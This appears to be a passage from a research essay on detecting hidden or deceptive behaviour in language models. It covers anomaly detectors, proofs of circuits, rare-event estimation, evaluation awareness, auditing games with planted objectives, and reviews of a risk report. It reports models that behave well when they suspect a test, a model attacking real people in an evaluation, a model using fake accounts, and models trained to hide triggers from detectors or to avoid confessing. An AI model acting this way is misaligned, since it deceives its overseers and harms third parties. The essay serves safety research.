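Without explanations of the kind ARC wants, researchers have tested simpler detectors that look for unusual activity inside a model. The research group EleutherAI built "quirky" models to test them. These models should answer as well as they can when a question mentions Alice, but use a fixed, unreliable method when it mentions Bob. On addition problems, for instance, Bob's method adds 1 to the first digit of the sum, so 12 + 14 = 36. Researchers give the detector only trusted examples with Alice, and it has to flag examples with Bob.

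In the first version of the test, a simple detector reached an average AUC-ROC of 0.95, but it could have done so by noticing that the name "Alice" was missing. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using 16 names that call for Alice's behaviour and 16 that call for Bob's. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names and only the easiest quarter of the questions. The test set used other names and the hardest quarter, so a good detector had to ignore harmless changes in names and difficulty.

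Most of the detectors measured how far a new input's activations lay from those on the trusted set. Others used estimates of how much each attention head affected the answer, or the features of a sparse autoencoder. The table shows the AUC-ROC for some of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B, average detector | Mistral 7B, best | Llama 3.1 8B, average detector | Llama 3.1 8B, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
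| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.976 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

The best detectors did well on arithmetic, but no detector worked on every task and model. Some failures occurred because Llama never properly learned Bob's behaviour on the science and hemisphere questions, which left little to detect. But the detectors also did poorly on city populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned the behaviour. The science task also had an extreme, unintended shift: over 99% of the right answers were "true" among the easy questions and "false" among the hard ones.

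The detectors did about as well on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer as on questions where their answers differ. The best single-input detector on Mistral had an AUC-ROC of 0.860 on the first group and 0.836 on the second. This is encouraging for the vault problem, where the output also looks normal. However, the detectors may have picked up the model's internal record of which type of name it had read instead of Bob's method.

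Using several detectors together may not help much. The scores of two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so the detectors tended to fail on the same ones. A probe modelled on the one that reliably caught sleeper agents scored only 0.642 on Mistral.

These experiments test something weaker than Christiano's proposal, because the detectors don't use an explanation of why the model does well on D. In the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, Eric Neyman of ARC says that distance in activation space gives directions that hardly affect the behaviour the same weight as those that affect it a lot. ARC would first find the features that explain the model's good performance on D, and then check only those features for outliers.

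### A 2026 detector that perturbs the weights

The strongest recent results come from a different measurement. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small changes to a model's weights and record how the loss on each input responds. If two inputs rely on the same machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input is

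average over z in D of Corr(loss on z, loss on x*)

where the loss on x* measures how well the altered model still predicts the original model's own answer. A low score means that no trusted input accounts for the behaviour.

The tiny network shows why this can work. Changing the 10 in front of the dormant unit makes no difference on D but changes the output when t = 2. No ablation revealed the unit because it has no effect on D, and the new input stands out for the same reason. Keenan and colleagues argue that backdoors in general should depend on such weights, because a backdoor that didn't would disturb the model's normal behaviour.

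The tests used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with several planted triggers. When the trigger was a biography describing the user as a software engineer, the new method scored an AUC-ROC of 0.982, against 0.761 for the best of four activation-based detectors. On a model trained to hide its trigger from an activation-based detector, that type of detector scored 0.660 and the new method scored 1.000. That model wasn't trained to hide from the new method, so this result doesn't show how well the method would work against an attacker who knew about it.

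The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition. But the test sums were no harder than the trusted ones, so this experiment left out the shift in difficulty that Johnston and colleagues had built into their test. This version also compared all the test inputs with one another instead of judging each as it arrived.

Whether the method raises false alarms on unfamiliar but harmless inputs remains largely untested. In the trigger experiments, the clean test conversations came from the same source as the trusted ones. In a separate experiment on image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues used a variant of the method to recognise images from unfamiliar datasets. It achieved an AUC-ROC of about 0.90 when the images were very different from those in training. They count this as a success, but if the images are harmless, flagging them is the mistake that Matolcsi predicted.

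Matolcsi's point about earlier, unnoticed subversion roughly corresponds to a trusted set that already contains the trigger. On one image classifier, contaminating 5% of the trusted set with the trigger lowered the detector's AUC-ROC from 0.984 to 0.931, but it could still recognise most attacks.

Computing time is another obstacle. Checking one input took about 26 seconds on a high-end processor for an 8-billion-parameter model, so checking a million inputs a day would need around 300 such processors. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster activation-based detector first and sending only suspicious inputs to the slower check. However, an input whose trigger the faster detector missed would then never reach the slower, better check.

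## Bounds that hold for every input in a stated set

Anomaly detection has to wait for a suspicious input to arrive. To reach a conclusion in advance, a researcher can give up averages and prove a worst-case bound instead. They choose a set of inputs, Z, and prove that the disagreement r(x) between the model and the explanation stays within a limit δ everywhere in it:

r(x) ≤ δ for every x in Z

This bound covers every input in Z, however rare. If Z contains every input that Q can produce, the bound therefore holds on Q, whatever the probabilities of those inputs. Percentile bounds from sampling always leave some share of P uncovered.

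### Circuits with a proof

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* calls a circuit input-robust if it meets this condition throughout a continuous region. The experiments used small image networks, and each region consisted of the neighbourhoods of three known images. A neighbourhood contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by at most ε. The components outside the circuit stay at zero.

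To prove the bound, the researchers join the network and the circuit into one larger network that feeds the same image to both. A program called a verifier then searches the region for an image on which the two outputs differ by more than δ. From the range of each pixel, it calculates a range that must contain each neuron's value, layer by layer, until it reaches the difference between the two outputs. If that final range stays within δ, the proof is complete. If it doesn't, the calculated range may be wider than the true range, so the verifier splits the region into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each. It stops when it finds a proof or a counterexample, or when it runs out of time.

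The search for a circuit starts from the whole network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still prove the bound. For comparison, the researchers ran the same search but checked each removal only on the three images themselves. They then asked the verifier whether the resulting circuits met the bound in the neighbourhoods of those images:

| Task | Size of network | Sampled circuits that passed | Time per circuit, sampling | Time per circuit, with proof |
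|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 0.3 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Small photographs | 72 filters | 46.5% | 0.2 seconds | 50 minutes |
| Steering an aircraft on a runway | 8 filters | 9.5% | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes |

Most of the sampled circuits therefore failed on images almost identical to the ones they had matched. The search used only three images, and using more might have produced better circuits. The pass rate also depends on the requirement. On the digits, a circuit had to keep the right answer's logit within 2 of the network's. When the researchers required only that the right answer keep at least half of its lead over the runner-up, 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

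The proven circuits were only slightly larger, with about 16 neurons on the digits compared with 13, but the difference depended on the size of the region. At ε = 0.005, 46% of the sampled digit circuits passed, and a proven circuit needed 14.5 neurons on average. At ε = 0.05, none of the sampled circuits passed, and a proven circuit needed 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons. A guarantee over a wider region can therefore require a circuit that explains very little because it is nearly the whole network.

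The same method can make ablation less arbitrary. The researchers held the image fixed and let the components outside the circuit take any activations that images in a region could produce. Across the four tasks, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zero ablation passed this test, as did 33% to 63% of those found with mean ablation.

### The dormant unit under a worst-case bound

In the tiny network, where a dormant unit adds 10·ReLU(t − 1) to g(x), a proof over the right region exposes the unit. If Z contains every t from 0 to 2, the unit adds between 0 and 10, so no δ below 10 holds across Z. With δ = 2, the verifier would return a counterexample such as t = 1.5, where the network and g differ by 5. A search that removes components one at a time would have to leave the unit in the circuit, and the researchers would find a component that does nothing on P, even if they had never suspected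 that t mattered.

But they would need a Z that extends far enough. On P, t never exceeds 1, so neighbourhoods of radius ε around inputs from P reach at most t = 1 + ε, where the difference is 10ε. With δ = 2, every radius up to 0.2 gives a valid proof that g matches the network to within δ, but the proof doesn't reveal the unit.

This example also shows why verifiers take so long. Suppose g(x) ranges from −5 to 5. The full network's output then ranges from −5 to 15. If a verifier subtracted one range from the other without accounting for the g(x) they share, it would bound the difference between −10 and 20, when the true range is 0 to 10. Real verifiers track some of these dependencies and recover others by splitting the region into pieces, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially.

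### Understanding that shortens a proof

The most direct way to prove something about every input is to test each one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether an explanation can make such a proof shorter. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, without MLPs, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

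The model's single attention head attends about 3.4 times more strongly to a number n than to n − 1, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to.

A proof here is a program that reads the model's weights and outputs a guaranteed accuracy, plus a mathematical argument that this figure never exceeds the true accuracy. The proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program performs. One shortcut uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, if the input is 12, 40, 7, 25, and the model is right both when 12 fills the first and third places and when 7 fills them, then it must be right on the original input. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers. Other shortcuts use the finding that attention from the last number in the list depends mostly on the size of the number attended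 to, and hardly at all on the last number itself.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up the parts | 2 million | 34.9% |
| The same, with a cruder approximation of one minor part | 2 million | 0.0003% |

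The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. That is good evidence for the explanation, since a false account of the model would not normally allow so much less computation with so little loss. But a guarantee of 95.3% leaves nearly 790,000 inputs on which the program could not establish that the model was right, and a trigger could be among them. Researchers could list those inputs and test them one by one here, but this would be impractical for a model with many more possible inputs.

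In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used such proofs to choose between explanations. They trained 100 small networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then calculates how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones. It counts an input as proven if the idealised network's logit for the right answer exceeds its other logits by more than that amount.

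An explanation from earlier research guaranteed only 0% accuracy for each of the 100 networks. A newer explanation guaranteed at least 95% for 45 of them, in about a third of the time needed to try every input. For about half of the networks, it still guaranteed only 0%, although they were almost perfectly accurate. When the researchers examined the failures, they found 45 networks whose weights departed from the newer explanation in specific ways. On the other 55, the guarantee averaged 91.7%.

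Ablation-style tests had not exposed the problem with the earlier explanation. When Wu, Jaburi and colleagues ran the published tests on a network for which that explanation could not be true, the results pointed in the same direction as before. The proofs were a stricter test, but a guarantee of 0% is only weak evidence against an explanation, because a poorly constructed proof can give 0% even when the explanation is good. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading explanations on accuracy and simplicity. Such proofs seem better suited to confirming an explanation than to refuting one.

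### How small errors empty a proof

Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a "pessimal ablation". A proof has to assume that the unexplained parts take the worst values that the researchers cannot rule out, rather than average or resampled values.

The head's attention depends slightly on the positions of the numbers as well as on their size. When Gross and colleagues set the dependence on position to zero, average accuracy barely changed, from 99.92% to 99.93%. By the usual standard for ablations, this dependence is irrelevant, but a proof still has to account for it on every input, including any where it might change the model's answer.

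Limits on small errors can also grow large when they are combined. A single table determines how strongly the head attends from each number to every other. One simple pattern, in which attention grows with a number's size, is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest pattern in the table, so replacing the table with that pattern alone causes little error. But calculating the full table means multiplying several large matrices, which a short proof is meant to avoid. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

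Suppose, for example, that each unit in a layer adds up 1,024 incoming errors, each multiplied by 1/32 or −1/32. If the signs are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel and their typical size stays the same, since √1,024/32 = 1. In the worst case, all the terms have the same sign and the error becomes 1,024/32 = 32 times larger. A proof that bounds each of three such layers separately has to allow for an error 32³ = 32,768 times the original. For an initial error of 0.001, that gives a bound of almost 33, although the typical error is still about 0.001.

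A 99% score is hard to turn into a guarantee. The missing 1% may be harmless noise, but to prove that, researchers have to understand why the noise cancels, and there may be no short explanation. Gross and colleagues suspect that there often isn't one, and suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates of what typically happens.

### Estimating the probability of an output nobody has seen

Unlike a faithfulness score, such estimates can give a probability for events too rare to appear in a sample. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem at ARC in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Given a model, a precisely defined input distribution D and an output of interest, the task is to estimate how often inputs from D lead to that output.

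They suggest using this to look for deceptive models. An auditor would choose a D that gives at least a tiny probability to every input the model could receive after release, then estimate how often the model does something catastrophic on D. Such a D makes W in the ratio bound finite but enormous. If some inputs are a billion times more common on Q than on D, the auditor has to show that the probability of catastrophe is below one in a trillion on D to guarantee that it is below 0.1% on Q. By the 3/n rule, that would take about three trillion draws with no catastrophe.

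Wu and Hilton experimented on language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a certain token getting the highest logit. They chose tokens for which this happens between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs, and established the true rates by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would usually produce no examples of the event.

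Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution that makes the event common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an input has a probability of one in a million under D, and a search finds a distribution that produces it half the time. Each occurrence then counts as 0.000002 instead of 1, so the average is still one in a million. Wu and Hilton found such distributions using gradients that indicate which tokens would raise the target's logit.

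The other two methods fit a distribution to the model's activations or logits and extend it to values the sample never reached, rather than looking for an input that causes the event. The better one splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs, so that 65,536 real activations give 4.3 billion artificial ones. It then counts how many of these would produce the target token.

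All four methods beat the best constant guess, though the simplest only barely did. Importance sampling was the most accurate, but it can't work if its search fails. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into 256 bits in a way that nobody can feasibly reverse. No search would find an input for a given output, but you could still estimate the probability as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random.

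Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, re-examined the same models and found that search often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had adjusted all the estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them. This adjustment hid the failure, and nobody could make it in a real audit. The recombination method never estimated zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

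Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, varies them, keeps the closest again, and multiplies the fractions kept at each stage. If a tenth are kept at each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. The method was less biased than recombination, although its errors varied more from token to token. It did better on two of the three models and tied on the third when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but recombination did better when underestimates counted much more heavily. Someone checking for catastrophic behaviour would probably prefer the method that tends to overestimate the probability.

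None of these methods is designed to find a mechanism like the tiny network's dormant unit. They rely on gradients, final activations or logits, and the unit affects none of these on inputs from P.

A more recent ARC method, presented by Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, works from the weights without running any inputs through the network. It describes the input distribution by its averages, correlations and some finer statistics, and calculates how each layer changes that description. In the tiny network, suppose t follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. Then t exceeds 1 about once in 3.5 million inputs, so a sample of 65,536 would almost certainly contain no input that activates the unit. The calculation would still account for the unit, because its threshold is in the weights and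 the probability of exceeding that threshold follows from the mean and standard deviation.

The researchers tested the method on rare events in networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 units. Using about as much computation as 5,700 samples would take, its error stayed under 30% for events as rare as one in 570,000. The guarantees don't extend to trained networks, because training creates structure that the calculation would have to take into account. The researchers expect that this will require access to the training history, and they say the same of networks designed to defeat the method.

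### Choosing the set for a language model

For images, a natural region to study is the set of images that differ only slightly from a given image in each pixel. Text has no equivalent. Researchers could take all the points near a prompt in the space of vectors that represent its tokens, but a small neighbourhood may contain no other prompt, and a large one would consist mostly of points that correspond to no text. A prompt with a trigger phrase of several words added would normally lie outside the small neighbourhood of the original.

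Z could instead be every prompt up to a certain length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. Nobody can try them all, so the proof would have to rely on understanding the model. The transformers that Gross and colleagues studied have only about 8,300 weights and one layer, yet unexplained errors accumulated enough to ruin some of the proofs.

An accuracy guarantee also needs a definition of the right answer for every input. "The largest of four numbers" is such a definition, but nobody has one for a helpful and honest reply. A proof that a circuit is input-robust avoids this requirement by comparing the circuit with the network. It shows that the circuit describes the network's behaviour, but somebody still has to judge whether that behaviour is acceptable.

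Proof methods are still far from scaling to current language models. The largest network in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, the traffic-sign classifier, has about 273,000 parameters, calculated from its layer sizes. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026) described both compact proofs and provable circuit discovery as confined to small models because they are hard to scale to modern transformers. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead builds models whose circuits a solver can check against a symbolic description over a declared set of inputs, after attempts to verify circuits discovered in trained models failed. This approach is not meant to verify arbitrary language models, so it does little for a model already trained in the usual way.

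## What an auditor of a possibly deceptive model may conclude

Nobody can yet prove such bounds for a large language model, so an auditor has to judge the model from samples. The hardest case is a deceptive model, which behaves well when it predicts that it is being tested and pursues another goal when it doesn't. In an honest model, P and Q differ by accident and a mechanism that acts only on Q is bad luck, but in a deceptive model the difference between testing and deployment may itself trigger the mechanism.

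In the tiny network, t would then stand for the model's confidence that nobody is testing it. However many prompts the auditor tries, t stays below 1 unless the model misclassifies a test as real use.

### How often models suspect a test

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute. That figure counts every case in which the model raised the possibility, whether or not its behaviour changed.

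Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring an effect. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript, and a judge model scored how clearly the audited model's awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice. The connection was clear in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, as cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*.

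It isn't obvious whether a model that suspects it is being tested will behave better or worse than it does in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that reason a lot about the tests they are in. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were behaving well to pass the tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the tests still gave some information about behaviour there.

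A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because a deceptive model would behave well there too.

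Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The cause could be better training or more awareness of being tested, and either would produce the same clean record.

Rates of suspicion also give a rough measure of how far apart P and Q are. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models. Depending on the model, they wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions that OpenAI analysed from its coding agent, Codex. A model's suspicion depends on what it reads, so the rate can't differ between P and Q by more than the total variation distance, TV. Even the closest pairing of these figures gives

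TV ≥ 0.57 − 0.235 = 0.335

The upper bound on how often a model and its explanation choose different top answers is ε + TV. For that test and those sessions, the bound is at least 33.5%, even if the explanation matches the model on every test input. The true rate of disagreement may be far lower, but this bound can't show that.

### One audit, sentence by sentence

Suppose an auditor has an explanation of a chat model that recovers 99% of the loss. After settling on the explanation, the auditor tested it on 10,000 harmless prompts drawn at random from a large collection. Disagreement on each prompt stayed within the limit of 2 nats of KL divergence, and all the model's answers were acceptable.

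The auditor may write these sentences:

- "On 10,000 prompts from this collection, the explanation recovered 99% of the loss." The report should also name the ablation and the baseline.
- "With 95% confidence, the model and the explanation disagree by more than 2 nats on at most 0.03% of prompts from this collection."
- "With 95% confidence, the model gives an unacceptable answer to at most 0.03% of prompts from this collection."

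The two limits come from the 3/n rule. The last one doesn't depend on the explanation, since anybody who read the 10,000 answers could have written it. It is also weaker than it sounds, because a model that answers a million such prompts a day could give 300 unacceptable answers in that time.

Other conclusions need an assumption that the auditor should state next to them:

| Conclusion | Assumption it needs |
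|---|---|
| At most 0.3% of answers in real use will be unacceptable | No prompt is more than ten times as common in real use as in the collection |
| Nothing outside the explanation affects the answers on these prompts | The omitted parts don't cancel one another or supply a constant that matters |
| The model behaves the same way when it doesn't suspect a test | Suspicion doesn't change its answers |
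| The model has no planted trigger | Nobody who could alter the training data or the weights planted one |

The auditor can partly test some of these assumptions. To test the one about suspicion, they could separate the runs in which the model mentioned a possible test from those in which it didn't. If the model mentioned one in 96% of runs, as in AISI's test, 400 of the 10,000 would remain. With no failures among those 400, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.75% on the failure rate in such runs, 25 times the original limit. Harmless chat prompts would probably arouse less suspicion than AISI's tests did, so more runs might remain. But a model can suspect a test without mentioning it, and a prompt that seems real to the model may still lack whatever would trigger a hidden mechanism.

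Some sentences don't follow from the score even with generous assumptions about sampling:

- "A deceptive mechanism could account for at most 1% of the model's behaviour." The missing 1% is a share of average loss on harmless prompts, and a dormant mechanism adds nothing to it.
- "The model is 99% likely to be honest." A share of recovered loss is not a probability that a model is honest.
- "The model has no hidden objective." An honest model and a patient deceiver could both produce all the results above.

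Suppose an auditor tests a model on 10,000 harmless prompts and sees no misbehavior. Before the audit, they gave a 90% chance to the model being honest, 5% to it being a careless deceiver that misbehaves on one harmless prompt in a thousand, and 5% to it being a patient deceiver that never misbehaves on such prompts. A careless deceiver would produce this clean record only about once in 22,000 audits, so the auditor can practically dismiss that possibility. The chance of a patient deceiver rises slightly, from 5% to 5.3%, because it would produce the same clean record as an honest model.

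The audit lowered the total chance of deception from 10% to 5.3%, but only by ruling out careless deception. Raising the explanation's score to 99.9% wouldn't lower the remaining 5.3% unless honest models were more likely than patient deceivers to get such a score.

### Searching for behaviours that researchers planted

An auditor can also search for the hidden behaviour directly. Researchers test such searches by planting a behaviour in a model and seeing whether someone who doesn't know about it can find it.

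In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. It did whatever it predicted would score well with reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite this exercise as evidence for internal tools, because the teams that had them did better than a team that had no access to the data. That comparison can't separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the data, and it covers only one model.

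In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. They taught each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. The combinations gave 56 models.

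The investigator was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each model went through 16 runs per tool. Some of the results were as follows:

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
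| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts on which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model must continue as its own answer | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outside the model. Their advantage seems to come from a second AI model that writes varied inputs, since without it the same techniques did no better than plain chat. The investigator performed worse with steering towards honesty, which changes the model's activations.

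Other internal tools helped on easier targets. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on example conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could find relevant evidence without helping, because the agent used the tool too little, couldn't distinguish the evidence from noise, or didn't use the evidence to form a guess.

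A hidden behaviour is a poor test of tools that inspect a model's internals if the model will describe that behaviour when asked. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) therefore controlled what questioning could reveal. The study trained 720 small models to answer yes or no according to a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model receives ten facts, such as the level of oversight and whether logging is on, and decides whether to violate a safety policy. The rule uses one to four of these facts. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a confident explanation based on the wrong facts.

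An AI agent saw a model's answers to ten inputs, sometimes with the output of one internal tool, and had to predict the model's answers to 90 more. When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they gave no explanation or a false one, gradient-based tools raised the agent's accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing, the technique behind attribution graphs, gave no reliable benefit.

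Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what an internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the model's answer to what the auditor already has from the sampled answers and the model's explanation. If questioning has already revealed the rule, I is 0 and no internal tool can improve the prediction. A gain of 5 percentage points requires at least 0.005 nats, so the tools that helped may have added very little information.

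A rule with four facts has 16 branches, so ten inputs leave at least six untested. *Pando* therefore partly tests prediction on untested inputs, although these come from the same distribution as the tested ones. The circuit-tracing tool did not help with the untested branches, although it was the natural candidate to do so.

Planted behaviours may also make internal tools look more useful than they are. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B gave a wrong description of a short function's return value in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the function's parameters were renamed from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". An AI agent had to predict whether such edits would change the behaviour. Three tools that read activations, all useful in earlier auditing games, didn't improve its predictions.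 Their outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never stated that one caused the other. Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations, so the result doesn't cover ablation or patching, which circuit analysis depends on.

### What a failed search is worth

All these experiments measure how often an investigator finds or predicts a behaviour that exists, not whether anyone can show that a model has no hidden behaviour. In *AuditBench*, every model has a hidden behaviour, and the investigator always makes ten guesses. It would also make ten guesses about an honest model, and someone would have to check them.

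A failed search is still evidence against a hidden behaviour. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour like those in *AuditBench*, runs one search, checks all ten guesses and finds that none is right. If the search finds such behaviours 35.5% of the time, the chance falls to 6.7%. With the best tool, which finds them 58% of the time, it falls to 4.5%. On the easiest group of models, that tool succeeded 86.6% of the time, which would lower the chance to 1.5%.

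Repeating the search helps less than it would if every run had the same independent chance of success, because some behaviours are consistently harder to find. With an independent 35.5% chance per run, 16 runs would all fail in fewer than one in a thousand audits. But with chat alone, the investigator identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs and a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. With Petri's transcripts, the figures were 37 and 41. Switching to a different method can therefore help more than repeating the same one. A real deceptive model might also be much harder to catch than anything in the benchmark, in which case none of these percentages would apply.

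Nanda (2025) is fairly optimistic that interpretability could show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that failing to find a problem is only weak evidence that none exists. Researchers could miss something, or a capable model might learn to arrange its computation so that their tools can't read it.

The opposing argument is that a deceptive model can tell its testers whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal computation as well seems harder. Internal evidence might therefore catch some models that pass every behavioural test, even if it is unreliable by itself. Nanda accepts this much, and recommends interpretability as one of several layers of defence because its errors may be unrelated to those of other methods.

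How much an internal check adds to behavioural tests depends on whether both miss the same deceptive models. If the tests miss 10% of deceptive models, the check misses 60%, and their failures are independent, only 6% would go undetected. The check would then be worth having even though it misses more models than it catches. If it misses every model that the tests miss, 10% would still go undetected and the check would add nothing.

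Internal tools may do relatively better on commercial models than on these benchmarks. A commenter on Nanda's post noted that companies put far more effort into making a product sound friendly than researchers put into their test models. A commercial model's statements about itself may therefore be less trustworthy, compared with its internals, than a test model's. *Pando* supports this on a small scale, because gradient-based tools helped only when the models' own explanations were missing or false. *AuditBench* suggests the opposite. On its models with the stronger training against confession, which come closest to a determined deceiver, tools that had helped on easier targets often made the investigator perform worse.

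I think the argument for using both kinds of evidence is sound, but the measured benefit so far is a few percentage points. That is too little to support the claim that a model has no hidden objective.

### How reviewers word their confidence

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that unknown, severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, such as a dormant mechanism with a trigger, it claims that the expected harm is low. It also lists as a limitation that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

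The "very unlikely" judgment rests on four arguments: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately bad training processes, the training of the models in question, and an alignment assessment. Anthropic rates each as making such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate arguments can make a strong case if they fail independently. If each cut the odds of misalignment to a third, together they would cut the odds 81-fold, but if one hidden flaw would defeat all four, the true reduction could be close to threefold. Test awareness might be a shared flaw in at least two of them, because the alignment assessment and the record of earlier models both rely at least partly on tests.

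METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

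This wording separates a judgement about risk from a judgement about the evidence for it. METR's reason also avoids the problem of untested inputs, because if a model can't carry out a catastrophe, it doesn't matter much what mechanism it hides or what would activate it. But that reason weakens as models become more capable, and it holds only if the model isn't also hiding its abilities.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, described their review as relatively lightweight, and disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic requested no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a later review based on much more access, was similarly divided. It agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

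Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim fragile if an independent party can't reproduce the check or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim, though the claim may still be true. In their view, behavioural tests can show that a model has some capability or that its bias is within some limit. They can't show that a model has no hidden objective or isn't deceptive, because a model that hides an objective during testing produces the same test results as one that never had it. Yet laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that deception and hidden objectives are absent. Under each of the seven instruments that Seth and Sankarapu examined most closely, outside verifiers lacked some of the access that the required evidence depends on.

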